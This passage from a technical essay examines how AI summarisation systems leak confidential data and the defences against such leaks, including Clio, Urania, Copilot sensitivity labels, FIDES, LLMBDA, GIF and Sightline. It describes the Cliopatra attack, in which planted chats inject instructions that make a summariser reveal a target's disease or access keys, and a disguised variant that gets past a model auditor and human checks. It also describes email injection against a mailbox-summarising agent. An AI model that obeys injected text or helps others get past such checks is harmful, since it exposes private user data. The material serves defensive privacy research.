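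| Models running the copy of Clio | Target joined the planted cluster | Disease named, simple version | Disease named, stronger version | Disease found without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 43 | 34 | 39 | 17 |
| Llama | 52 | 37 | 42 | 20 |
| Gemma | 46 | 37 | 44 | 19 |
| Qwen | 89 | 71 | 81 | 65 |

With Claude models, half of the simple version's 34 successes were therefore lucky guesses, and the stronger version's 39 must include some too. The 17 in the last column are more serious, because an attacker who answers only after finding a disease can be almost certain of being right. All 17 were correct, as were all those for Llama and Gemma and all but one for Qwen. For Claude's 17 targets, the baseline would have been right about a quarter of the time.

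The attack works only if the first model includes the disease in its answer, which the attacker can't control. Claude Haiku 3 included it in 49 of 100 answers and Qwen's small model in 73. This arguably didn't violate the instruction, which lists names, locations and contact details as examples of what to omit, but not illnesses. The copy of Clio may also have been easier to attack than the original at the summarising step. The prompt that Annamalai and colleagues print for that step doesn't say to omit private information, although Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's does.

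Targets are better protected when there are more genuine chats. When the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one, the attack on Claude models found the disease for 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 chats, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. It made no mistakes at any size, though at 100,000 chats it was right about only two people. Annamalai and colleagues regard even two as a serious breach, because a privacy promise is supposed to cover everyone.

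An attacker who doesn't know the minimum cluster size can plant more chats than necessary. With Claude models, 9 per cent of targets' chats joined the cluster when 1,000 chats were planted among the 100,000, compared with 5 per cent when 49 were planted. But the summarising model reads a sample of only 50 chats from the cluster, so with 1,000 planted chats, a target's chat that joins has about a 5 per cent chance of being read.

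The method also works outside medicine. In a second test, 100 chats each contained a request for help with an app and a random 24-character access key. The attack recovered 56 of the keys, which nobody could have guessed. These chats were unusually easy targets because each included an instruction to keep the key exactly as written.

The same weakness affects an agent that summarises a single mailbox, as in Costa and colleagues' example of a summary sent to a manager. Anyone who can email that mailbox can add text that the agent will read alongside the confidential messages. If the agent later writes to the sender, or the sender can see the summary, the injected text may determine which secrets the agent reveals.

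### Why the auditor passed the leaks

When the attack knew five symptoms, it found a disease from 163 descriptions across the four model families. Annamalai and colleagues then gave those descriptions to Clio's auditor, which marked none as a privacy violation and gave 58 per cent the top score of 5. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for all of them made no difference.

The auditor explained that the descriptions named nobody, that age and gender are common facts, and that the illnesses were generic. This is defensible on the scale it was using, where a score of 3 is acceptable and covers texts that narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. A description of a 47-year-old man with lung cancer probably fits that many. An example in the auditor's instructions gives the top score to a discussion of a user's suicidal thoughts. The scale measures how easily a stranger could identify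 somebody, but this attacker already knows who the target is and lacks only the disease. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio promised privacy in a much broader sense than the absence of names.

They also built a disguised version of the attack, in which the published description looks like an ordinary request about a research topic that happens to mention the disease. The target's age, gender and symptoms appeared in all the undisguised descriptions but in at most 15 per cent of the disguised ones. A person checking the disguised descriptions would have little reason to stop them. With the disguise, the share of targets whose disease the attack found fell from 26 to 25 per cent with Claude models and from 37 to 13 per cent with Gemma, but rose from 23 to 44 per cent with Llama.

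### Anthropic's response and the outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing it. By their account, the company replied promptly, commented on how feasible the attack was, and acknowledged the overall risk. It said it was exploring better filtering at the extraction and summary steps, and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had instead widened access in a pilot. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They saw only clusters and totals, which Anthropic then published. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff read every cluster description before passing it on.

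Anthropic also commissioned an audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors received the clusters, a list of privacy harms to look for, $1,000 in Claude credit, and two weeks to identify users or find any other violation. They found none, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated phrases peculiar to that project. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation, since it identifies no person or organisation, but plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording.

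The appendix discusses attackers who plant conversations, though it doesn't mention *Cliopatra* by name. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker could gain. It announces the period a study covers only afterwards, so attackers wouldn't know when to plant their chats or what question the study would address. The chats would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large number of conversations, form a tight enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

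Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit did not consider this kind of attacker. Opening the system to outside researchers lets them and people they know learn a study's design in advance, and publishing the clusters lets attackers read them. Clio's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to plant many conversations, possibly millions. Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's own threat report as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate at that scale. They argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the most practical one. Tamkin and colleagues had already described networks of automated accounts on Claude, but they also reported that Clio helped Anthropic find and ban them.

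The audit and the attack are compatible, because the Imperial team worked from finished clusters and could not have planted any chats. Their result is good evidence about people who only read what Anthropic publishes. For attackers who also submit chats, a rough calculation supports Anthropic on the risk to any particular user. Suppose a study samples 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or one in 400. The attacker must submit about 19,600 chats to get 49 into the sample. The target's own chat still has a one in 400 chance of selection, which the attacker cannot raise. Even if the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time at this size, its chance against one person with one relevant conversation would be about 1 in 20,000.

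That protection comes mostly from random sampling, and the rewriting adds very little. A company that used the same method to summarise all 1,000 conversations its staff had with an assistant last month would not have that protection, and would be about as vulnerable as the copy of Clio in the main experiment.

### Differential privacy

Another approach is to limit mathematically how much any one conversation can affect what is published. *Differential privacy* applies to a procedure M that uses some randomness to turn a set of records into an output. Let D and D′ be two sets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

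Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here exp(ε) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power ε, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is small, anything the procedure might publish is almost equally likely with and without Lindqvist's conversation. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities must be equal, which is noninterference.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular conversation is in the data. Leaving δ aside, the output can multiply the reader's odds by at most exp(ε). With ε = 0.04, the reader's estimate can rise to at most 10.4 per cent, and with ε = 1 it can rise to at most 23 per cent. With ε = 10, it can rise above 99.9 per cent, so a system can be differentially private and still give almost no protection.

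The inequality must hold for every possible D, including one in which an attacker wrote all the other conversations. We therefore don't need to decide which attackers are realistic, a question on which Anthropic disagrees with Annamalai and colleagues.

### How Urania uses it

Urania, which researchers at Google built, produces the same kind of overview as Clio with this guarantee. Like Clio, it has a model condense each conversation and converts the result into an embedding. Liu and colleagues then add randomness wherever information about the conversations would otherwise pass into the output:

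1. A differentially private clustering method calculates the centre of each cluster, and each conversation goes to the nearest centre.
2. The system adds random noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
3. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts how often each keyword occurs, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent words.
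4. A model writes the summary from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The ε of the whole system is the sum of the ε values for the clustering, the sizes and the keyword counts. The last step adds nothing to ε, because processing an output that is already differentially private cannot weaken the guarantee. If the keyword list itself comes from private conversations, the system has to compile it in a differentially private way too, which adds to the total ε.

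An injected instruction may change which keywords the model picks, but it can add at most five words to the count, all from the fixed list, and no text from the chat reaches the model that writes the summary. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people had created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They write that the guarantee makes it impossible for prompt injection to extract sensitive data. This is a fair description for practical purposes because they report a total ε of at most 0.04 for the aggregate statistics, but it would overstate the protection at a much larger ε.

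Annamalai and colleagues attacked a simplified Urania at much larger values of ε. The system's keyword list contained every age, gender and disease in the test, which favoured the attacker. With Claude models and ε = 25, 48 per cent of the diseases the attack reported were correct, compared with 100 per cent for Clio, because noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into Urania's summary. With ε = 50, the figure was 65 per cent for Claude and 100 per cent for Qwen. Annamalai and colleagues concede that such values give inadequate guarantees, so the experiment doesn't test Urania at a sensible setting. Kairouz, who works at Google, co-wrote both papers, so the comparison between the two companies' systems isn't independent.

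The guarantee makes Urania's summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified Clio on the same conversations and checked how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. The share was 72 per cent with a total ε of 17 and 8 per cent with a total ε of 5, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

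Later designs lose less information. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to ask and sorts each conversation into categories that would answer them. It then publishes an artificial table with approximately the same statistics as the real one. An analyst could use this table to find out which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. On one set of conversations, SHIP was 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method on questions with definite answers.

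Even when ε is small, the guarantee covers only one conversation, and a person may have many. If Lindqvist discussed her illness in 50 conversations, an ε of 0.04 for each adds up to 2, and the odds could change by a factor of 7. Differential privacy also doesn't protect a secret that many people share. If 300 employees ask an assistant what will happen to them when the Gothenburg lab closes, a differentially private summary can report the closure, because it would do so even if any one of their conversations were left out.

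### Why it doesn't work for a single memo

Noise can hide one person's data while leaving large counts roughly accurate. If a single count uses an ε of 0.04, the noise typically changes it by about 25. That is 1 per cent of a cluster of 2,500 conversations, but 25 times a count of one. Chen and colleagues restrict their system to questions about a whole dataset because, they write, retrieving information from individual records is inherently less compatible with privacy.

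For a summary of one document, the dataset is the document. To protect its contents, the procedure has to satisfy the inequality when any other memo takes its place, so a summary of the Lindqvist memo must be almost as likely to come out of a memo about the canteen. Suppose there are N possible memos, each with its own correct summary, and the procedure produces the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time. With δ = 0, the inequality requires it to give each of the other N − 1 summaries a probability of at least 0.9 / exp(ε), even when it is summarising the Lindqvist memo. Together these can't exceed the remaining 10 per cent, so

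(N − 1) × 0.9 / exp(ε) ≤ 0.1, and therefore exp(ε) ≥ 9 × (N − 1).

With only 1,001 possible memos, exp(ε) must be at least 9,000, so ε must be at least about 9. With a million, ε must be at least about 16. A summary that is usually right must therefore have an ε so large that the privacy guarantee means very little.

Differentially private paraphrasing of single texts has the same limit. One method makes the model's choice of each word random enough to satisfy the inequality, then adds up the ε of all the words. An ε of 1 per word would make the text hardly usable. For example, if "cancer" has a 90 per cent chance of appearing at some point in a paraphrase of the Lindqvist memo, it must have at least a 33 per cent chance at the same point in a paraphrase of a memo about a broken hip. Yet even for the sixteen-word summary of the Lindqvist memo, the total ε would be 16, which allows a reader's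 odds to change by a factor of almost nine million.

If the company has enough employees, it could use differential privacy to publish roughly how many were on sick leave last year, but not to tell a supplier why a particular delivery has moved.

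## Giving a summary the same restrictions as its sources

A company that can't measure how much a summary discloses can assume it discloses everything in its source documents and restrict it as tightly as those documents. The summary's label is then the join of the labels of everything the writer used. Governments applied this rule to human writers long before anyone applied it to language models.

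### Derivative classification and compilation

Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, sets out how US officials classify national security information. It distinguishes original classification from *derivative classification*, which it defines as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form information that is already classified" and marking the result to match the source. A summary of a secret cable is therefore also secret. The official who writes it needs no authority to classify information, because applying the source's marking involves no new decision. If the sources have different declassification dates, the summary gets the latest one, so the rule is a join of durations as well as of levels.

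Writers need to carry forward only the "pertinent" markings. Agencies mark which portions of a document are classified, so someone who uses only an unclassified paragraph of a secret report can write an unclassified note. This works because people usually know which paragraph they drew from. A language model with the whole report in its input can't reliably identify which parts it used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this mixing of inputs as the main difficulty in tracking information through agents.

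The order also covers *compilation*. Unclassified items can together be classified if combining them reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standard for secrecy and that none of the items reveals alone. A join can't represent this, because joining public labels always gives a public label. Suppose the company's website lists its labs, a property register shows that the lease in Gothenburg ends in June, and a recruitment site shows the company hiring for every lab except that one. An agent combining these facts might write that the Gothenburg lab is probably closing, and the join would label that sentence public.

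Denning made the join no stricter than necessary because a reader allowed to see every input could combine them without help. The compilation rule accounts for readers who could combine the inputs but never would. This difference matters more for agents than for clerks, because an agent can search and connect many more documents. Inheriting labels keeps a summary at least as restricted as its sources, but somebody has to notice when it should be more restricted.

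### Labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft sells the most widely documented software for giving a summary the same restrictions as its sources. Its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and its Purview software lets a company attach sensitivity labels to files and emails. A label can add a footer to a file and encrypt it so that only certain people can open it. In guidance for agent developers, Microsoft asks whether a summary of a "Highly Confidential" document should inherit that label, and warns that without an explicit requirement each development team will decide for itself.

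Copilot gives its output the highest label among its sources. In an example on a Microsoft training page, Copilot drafts a proposal from a financial analysis labelled "Highly Confidential" and a competitive brief labelled "Confidential", and the proposal is labelled "Highly Confidential". The inherited label replaces a lower one that somebody applied by hand, but never a higher one.

In June 2026 that page still listed only Word, PowerPoint and Outlook as programs where Copilot passed labels on. Files that Copilot generated, such as a report a user requested in a chat as a Word document, did not inherit labels automatically. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) and *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (Collab365, 2026) both report that Microsoft announced a change to this in its release notes of 1 July 2026. Copilot now gives a generated file the highest label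 it finds in the data it used.

The older and newer features handle a failure to apply a label differently. When Copilot drafts text in an existing document and can't apply the inherited label, it doesn't add the text, according to Microsoft's documentation. When it generates a new file and can't apply the label, the user gets a notification and should classify the file before sharing or storing it. Labeling the new file correctly then depends on the user reading the notification and acting on it.

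Many outputs still carry no label. The table combines Microsoft's documentation with 2026 announcements, including one in Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026).

| What Copilot produces | Label on it |
|---|---|
| New document, presentation or email based on labelled files | Highest label among the files |
| File generated by Copilot, since July 2026 | Highest label in the data used |
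| Spoken overview saved to OneDrive | Strictest label among the sources |
| Spoken overview kept only in a notebook | None |
| Reply in the chat window | None, though the window displays the highest label in the data used |
| Answer drawn from messages in Teams chats and channels | None, even if the team or chat has a label |
| Answer about the date, time or recipients of a labelled meeting | None |
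| Answer drawn from outside data through a plugin | None, because Copilot Chat doesn't recognise those labels |

Chat replies are the important gap in applying source restrictions to summaries. According to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, labels do not apply directly to prompts or responses. The label on the screen shows how sensitive the sources are, but it isn't attached to the reply's text, so it doesn't carry over when a user retypes a two-sentence summary into an email to a supplier.

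The row about meetings describes a small standing declassification. A question about a labelled meeting's agenda returns labelled data, but "What meetings do I have on Monday?" returns the times without a label. Microsoft has in effect decided that times are less sensitive than contents. That rule would suit the Lindqvist memo, since the supplier needs only a date, but it would also return unlabelled times from a calendar full of hospital appointments.

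### Why the highest label is not always the join

Administrators give each Purview label a priority number, and Copilot picks the highest. If each label is stricter than the ones below it, this is exactly the join. But if two labels admit groups of people and neither group contains the other, the label Copilot picks will admit someone the other label excludes.

Suppose the company turns its two lists of readers for the Lindqvist memo into a "Health" label and a "Closure" label, and Copilot drafts a document from one file of each kind. Under the join, only the manager and the personnel director could read the draft, because they are on both lists. But if "Closure" has the higher number, the draft gets that label and its permissions, and the finance director can read about the illness. If "Health" has the higher number, Lindqvist can read that her lab is to close. Microsoft says a higher number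 "usually" means greater sensitivity, and a single number can't guarantee more than that when each label allows a reader the other excludes.

The rule also depends on the sources being labelled, because a summary of an unlabelled memo has no label to inherit. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control for Copilot Cowork, one of Microsoft's agents, that would keep unlabelled files out of its answers if Purview had already classified their contents as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027. In Copilot, the inherited label is also only a default, since users can replace it, or remove it if their company doesn't make labels mandatory.

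Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, displays a label above its answer but doesn't enforce it against everyone who can read the answer. The agent checks whether the person asking may extract text from a source, but not whether everyone else in the channel may. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent could therefore summarise a file that some members can't open. In such a channel, Channel Agent is a privileged agent, and those members can read its summary despite the label. The person asking sees a warning, and administrators can switch the agent off.

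Microsoft's encryption also has a stricter option, which lets a file's owner allow people to view the file but not extract text from it. Copilot then won't summarise the file and offers a link instead, so only people with access to the file can read it. A link is often a good substitute for a summary among colleagues, but it doesn't help a supplier who can't open it.

### The confidential emails of early 2026

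A company can set a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with a given label. In early 2026 several outlets reported that Copilot had been summarising confidential emails despite such a rule. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that customers had noticed the problem in Copilot Chat by 21 January. On 3 February Microsoft attributed it to a code error affecting emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the incident was narrower than the news coverage suggested. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

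In a statement printed by The Stack, Microsoft said the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The user had written the emails. The error let protected data reach the model, but Copilot did not release it to anyone excluded by a label. The error did remove a safeguard against a later release, because the user could now have an unlabelled summary of a confidential email in the chat window.

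The working version of the rule also reveals a little. When a writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked about an invented "Project Bunny" after the fix, Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows that in the autumn Copilot told users that company policy had kept some relevant content out of the answer. This is harmless when the user can open the file anyway, but a supplier who asked why a delivery had moved and received the same message would learn that the reason is confidential.

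### How FIDES carries labels through an agent

An agent reads and writes many times before it finishes a task, so its software has to carry labels through every step. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES at Microsoft to do this. This *label propagation*, also called taint tracking, works as follows in its basic form:

1. Each tool returns data with a label, either for the whole result or for individual fields.
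2. The software adds the result to the conversation and joins its label to the conversation's label.
3. Anything the model writes next gets the label of the whole conversation, because nobody can tell which parts the model used.
4. Before a tool call sends anything out, the software checks that everyone who can read the channel may read data with that label. If not, it stops the call.

An agent that has read two files may write only to the readers they share:

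{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The software would stop an email to A and B, because A may not read the second file. For a group chat, the software checks every participant, which Channel Agent doesn't do. All of this happens in ordinary code outside the model, so an instruction hidden in an email may change what the model writes but can't change who is allowed to receive it.

Labelling individual fields has the same purpose as marking the portions of a classified report. If the personnel system returns the diagnosis and the end date of the leave as separate fields, the company can give the date a less restrictive label. This helps only as long as the model sees the date without the diagnosis.

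### What the agent's choices reveal

Costa and colleagues prove that this tracking can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. Let d₁ be the data at the start of a run, and let g stand for the combined effect of the steps the agent then took. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public part

for every d₂ that differs from d₁ only in its secrets. So if somebody replayed exactly the same steps on a different memo, everything public would come out the same. Noninterference is stricter, because it requires the same public result even when the agent is free to take different steps on the other memo.

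The difference between the two is what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose the company has published two standard notices for suppliers, one about short delays and one about site closures. The assistant reads the memo and sends the supplier the notice about closures. The notice is public and contains nothing from the memo, so it can pass a check on the label of the outgoing text. Replaying the same step on another memo would send the same notice, so explicit secrecy holds, but the supplier has still learned that the lab is closing. The order and timing of tool calls can also reveal information, and Costa and colleagues exclude timing from their model.

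They accept this gap because they consider noninterference too restrictive. It would more or less prevent an agent from doing anything visible to the public after reading a secret. They point out that web browsers and earlier systems for tracking data on phones made the same compromise.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, argue against the compromise. They object that with FIDES, an auditor looking at a particular run can't tell whether a value that got through was an intended release or a leak. They designed LLMBDA, a small programming language for agents, and proved that every program in it, including those the model writes during the task, satisfies a form of noninterference suited to random outputs. The proofs are in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs.

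They also show how easily label tracking can miss a leak. CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. An attacker can write code that changes a variable if a bank balance is low and leaves it alone if the balance is high. In the second case the variable keeps its public label, although its value reveals that the balance is high. This is an implicit flow, which Denning described almost fifty years before CaMeL was built.

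Even the theorem for LLMBDA doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. This leak is usually tolerable because it reveals only about one bit per run. But Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's checks ran inside an ordinary retry loop, which would let an attacker repeat the leak until they had the whole secret.

On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of resistance to prompt injection, an agent written in LLMBDA was about as useful as CaMeL with its checks turned off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This is good evidence that an agent that has to handle untrusted text can stay useful under strict tracking. We can conclude little from it about an agent that has read confidential text and has to write to outsiders, because there the tracking restricts the very messages the agent is meant to send.

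### Label creep

The main drawback of the conservative rule is *label creep*, the build-up of strict labels until people can share or act on very little. In the Lindqvist case, it starts with the first reply. The assistant reads the supplier's question and the order book, both of which the supplier may see, and then the memo, which only the manager and the personnel director may read in full. From then on, only those two people may read anything the assistant writes, including "20 March is possible".

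If the supplier next asks how wide the laboratory door is, the assistant can find the answer in a public floor plan. But the memo is still in the conversation, so the software gives the answer "1.2 metres" the same label and blocks it too. If the assistant enters the delivery in a shared calendar, the entry is also restricted. A second agent that plans warehouse shifts from the calendar then produces a rota that the warehouse staff are not allowed to read.

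With sets of readers, the problem can only get worse, because reading another document can remove permitted readers but never add them. After the memo, the permitted readers are the manager and the personnel director. Suppose the assistant then reads the manager's performance review, which is restricted to the personnel director and the chief executive. Only the personnel director may now see what the assistant writes. If it then reads a board paper restricted to the chief executive and the finance director, nobody may see what it writes.

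Starting a new conversation would clear the label, but if the assistant has saved notes to a file, any secrets in them would lose their restrictions too. Kim and colleagues therefore store labels with the files, so that a later session that reads the notes inherits them. To limit the spread of restrictions, their system counts only the files that a command opens, not all those it could have opened. They compared it with a permissive sandbox (a confined environment for running commands) that required approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office tasks, the labelled system needed about a sixth as many approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

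Creep also makes labels less informative. Kusenberg tested Copilot on files labelled "Highly Confidential" that described a fictional takeover, with invented figures and legal findings. The report Copilot wrote from them was also labelled "Highly Confidential". Copilot had followed the rule correctly, since the label records where the content came from, not whether it could hurt anyone. If half of a company's documents are "Highly Confidential" for such reasons, its staff are unlikely to take the label seriously, and Microsoft lets them change it.

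Some label creep is avoidable if the model doesn't read what it doesn't need. FIDES can store a restricted result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The assistant can then forward the memo to the personnel director without reading it, and the conversation keeps its old label. With such measures and strict checks, FIDES completed 8 per cent more AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with OpenAI's o1. These models are old, but the reason for the gain doesn't depend on them. LLMBDA lets a program open a separate conversation for the memo and discard it afterwards, so the memo's restrictions no longer affect the question about the door.

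Neither method helps with a summary, because a model can't summarise a document it hasn't read. FIDES can also assign a less restrictive label to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list, but free text keeps its sources' full restrictions.

### Writing the answer again without the restricted input

The conservative rule treats every input as if the model had used it. A more permissive rule would drop the labels of inputs that did not affect the output, but this requires identifying those inputs. Three recent methods attempt this, and their errors have different consequences.

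*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2024) presents a method that looks for a smaller set of inputs that is enough to produce the answer. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method estimates which inputs influenced the response, then has the model generate a new response from only those inputs. The new response is about as useful but can carry a less restrictive label. For the question about the door, the method would keep the floor plan and drop the memo, and the new answer would still be "1.2 metres" but with a public label.

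This approach is strong because the model writes the final answer in a second run, without ever receiving the memo, so it can't quote, paraphrase or hint at the memo. If the analysis wrongly drops an input that mattered, the answer gets worse but doesn't disclose the input.

The remaining leak comes from the selection of sources, because the analysis that makes it has access to all of them. Suppose the supplier asks whether 10 March is possible. If the memo lists the head of the lab as on leave until 14 March, it changes the answer, so the analysis keeps it and the software blocks the reply. If the memo listed no absence that month, the analysis might drop it, and a reply based on the order book would go out. The supplier can therefore learn something from whether a reply arrives. Explicit secrecy permits the same kind of leak, which is small for one question but can add up over many.

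The method also requires running the model a second time, and it does not help when the question is about the restricted input.

### Measuring influence in bits

*GIF*, short for Geometric Information Flow, keeps the answer as it is and estimates how much each passage of the input affected it. A language model represents words as long lists of numbers. The method imagines adding a small random disturbance U to the numbers for one passage, and asks how much an observer who sees the model's next word Y would learn about that disturbance. The measure is the mutual information I(U; Y), in bits. Computing it exactly is impractical, so the method uses an upper limit,

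I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log₂ det(I + σ²M) + a remainder that becomes negligible as σ² shrinks,

where I on the right is the identity matrix, det is the determinant, and σ² is the size of the disturbance. The matrix M combines two sensitivities: how far the disturbance moves the model's internal state, and how far that movement changes the probabilities of the next word.

In an example from the paper, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling an agent to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. The method attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's own hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the input. These numbers compare influence, not how many bits of the CV a reader could recover from the recommendation.

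A Lean proof guarantees that the limit does not understate the flow, but only for small disturbances around the prompt the model received. Confidentiality usually concerns larger changes. For example, a company wants to know whether the reply would be different if the memo gave a date other than "14 March", not whether it would shift if that date were very slightly blurred.

The two can come apart completely. Suppose the supplier asks whether the lab can take a delivery on 10 March, and the assistant reads the memo and answers "No" with near certainty. A slight blur leaves it nearly certain, so the measured influence is almost zero. Had the leave ended on 4 March, the answer would have been "Yes". Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, prove that this can happen. In their simplest case, a single number u decides between two words, with

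probability of the first word = 1 / (1 + exp(−20u)).

At u = 1, the first word is practically certain, and M is about 0.0000008. With σ² = 1, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit. At u = −1, the model writes the other word. The reply therefore reveals the sign of u, which is one bit if both signs were equally likely.

Such confident answers are common. Xu and colleagues found that the open model Qwen3-8B left less than 1 per cent of the probability to other words for one in five of its outputs. *GIF* reports near-perfect detection on its own tests, which covered injected instructions and leaks of private data. The weakness may therefore matter little for long replies that repeat many details, but it matters more for the short answers a company would most like to release.

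### Learning which inputs an answer uses

Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, uses attention as its signal instead. Current language models mostly consist of layers in which *attention heads* determine how much each word draws on earlier words. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to one passage can affect the output only through heads that attend to that passage. This suggests a simple test of whether an input influences the output. If no head attends to the input, small changes to it have no effect.

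Real models, though, read nearly everything at least a little, including many things they don't use. In one of the paper's examples, a model reads both a query and the punctuation that separates parts of the prompt, but only the query determines the answer. Xu and colleagues also construct an attention head that gives a passage only about two billionths of its attention, although changing the passage would reverse the output. So neither strong nor weak attention shows whether a model used a passage.

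Sightline therefore learns the difference from examples. It records how strongly each attention head attended to each input while the model wrote the answer, which gives 3,456 numbers per input for Qwen3-8B. A statistical model trained on calls with known answers turns these numbers into a score. In the example, the query scores +5.7 and the punctuation scores −6.7.

The last step sets the score below which an input loses its label. Suppose Xu and colleagues have labelled calls from 999 independent software projects and want to miss at most 1 per cent of the inputs that an answer used. They draw one used input from each project, sort the 999 scores, and take the tenth lowest as the threshold. If a new project comes from the same population, the score of a used input drawn from it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the other 999, so it has at most a 10 in 1,000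 chance of falling below the threshold.

On 2,103 groups of related software projects that the tool had not seen in training, it missed about 1 per cent. It removed between 44 and 66 per cent of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, which was 1.6 to 2.6 times as many as the best competing method. Each call takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. The tool also handles repeated content, unlike the obvious test of deleting one input to see whether the answer changes. If the closure appears in both the memo and a board paper, deleting either leaves the answer the same, so that test would treat both as irrelevant to the answer.

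The guarantee holds only on average across many projects, which is weak protection for secrets. If an assistant sends 10,000 replies a month that each depend on one restricted document, about 100 may go out without that document's label, and those may be the most damaging ones. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which fails if an attacker searches for questions that make the assistant use a document in a way the tool doesn't recognise. When the company can't see inside the model, Sightline has a smaller open model read the finished exchange instead. Xu and colleagues found this about as accurate, but it adds another assumption.

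The definition of "using" an input also matters. Xu and colleagues count an input as used if the answer visibly reflects its content or a decision based on it, and they give a refused request as an example of an unused input. But a refusal can itself leak confidential information, as it does when the assistant declines to comment on an absence only if it is medical. A careful person labelling the examples might count such a refusal as a decision based on the memo, but the definition doesn't guarantee that.

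The tools differ most in what happens when they fail to detect the memo's influence. With Siddiqui and colleagues' analysis, the supplier gets a poorer answer, but with *GIF* or Sightline, the supplier gets an answer generated with the memo in the model's context and wrongly labeled as unaffected by it. For sensitive files, it would be reasonable to use the measurements that need less computation to identify inputs that probably don't matter, and then run the model again without them.

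Even if they made no mistakes, these tools could remove only unnecessary labels. In the software that Xu and colleagues examined, only 12 to 14 per cent of inputs did not reach the output, so most labels were justified. Agents that open dozens of files to answer one question may well carry more unnecessary labels than that. But all four replies to the supplier, from the full translation to the bare date, depend on the Lindqvist memo. A perfect tool would remove the restriction on the width of the laboratory door but keep it on "20 March is possible", because the date comes from the memo. The supplier can have the date only if someone with the authority to release it decides to.

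## Having a person or a second model approve the text

The most direct way to make that decision is to have a person or a second model read the finished text before it goes out. Unlike inherited labels, review can let "20 March is possible" through and stop the one-sentence summary, although both come from the same memo. Review works only if the reviewer judges well and has the right to decide.

### Who may declassify

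Anyone who summarises a secret US government document can copy its marking onto the summary, but few people can remove a marking. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) gives that power to the official who originally classified the information, if still in the same post, that official's successor, a supervisor of either, and officials who have been given the power in writing. An agency that receives a request for a document containing another agency's secrets must refer the document to that agency. Under a similar rule, a reviewer of the Lindqvist memo who can speak for the company about the closure would still have to ask Lindqvist about disclosing her illness.

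The order also covers three situations that a helpful assistant could easily get wrong:

- A leak doesn't automatically declassify anything. If a local newspaper reports a rumour that the Gothenburg lab will close, an assistant that finds the article may treat the closure as public. But a reply from the company would turn the rumour into a fact.
- An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, if their existence is itself secret. This hides something only if the agency gives the same answer when it has no records. The company could similarly tell all suppliers that it never explains schedule changes.
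- In exceptional cases, the public interest in disclosure can outweigh the damage. The agency head or a senior official decides this "as an exercise of discretion", so the official who reviews the document can't settle it alone.

### Tear lines and summaries for a court

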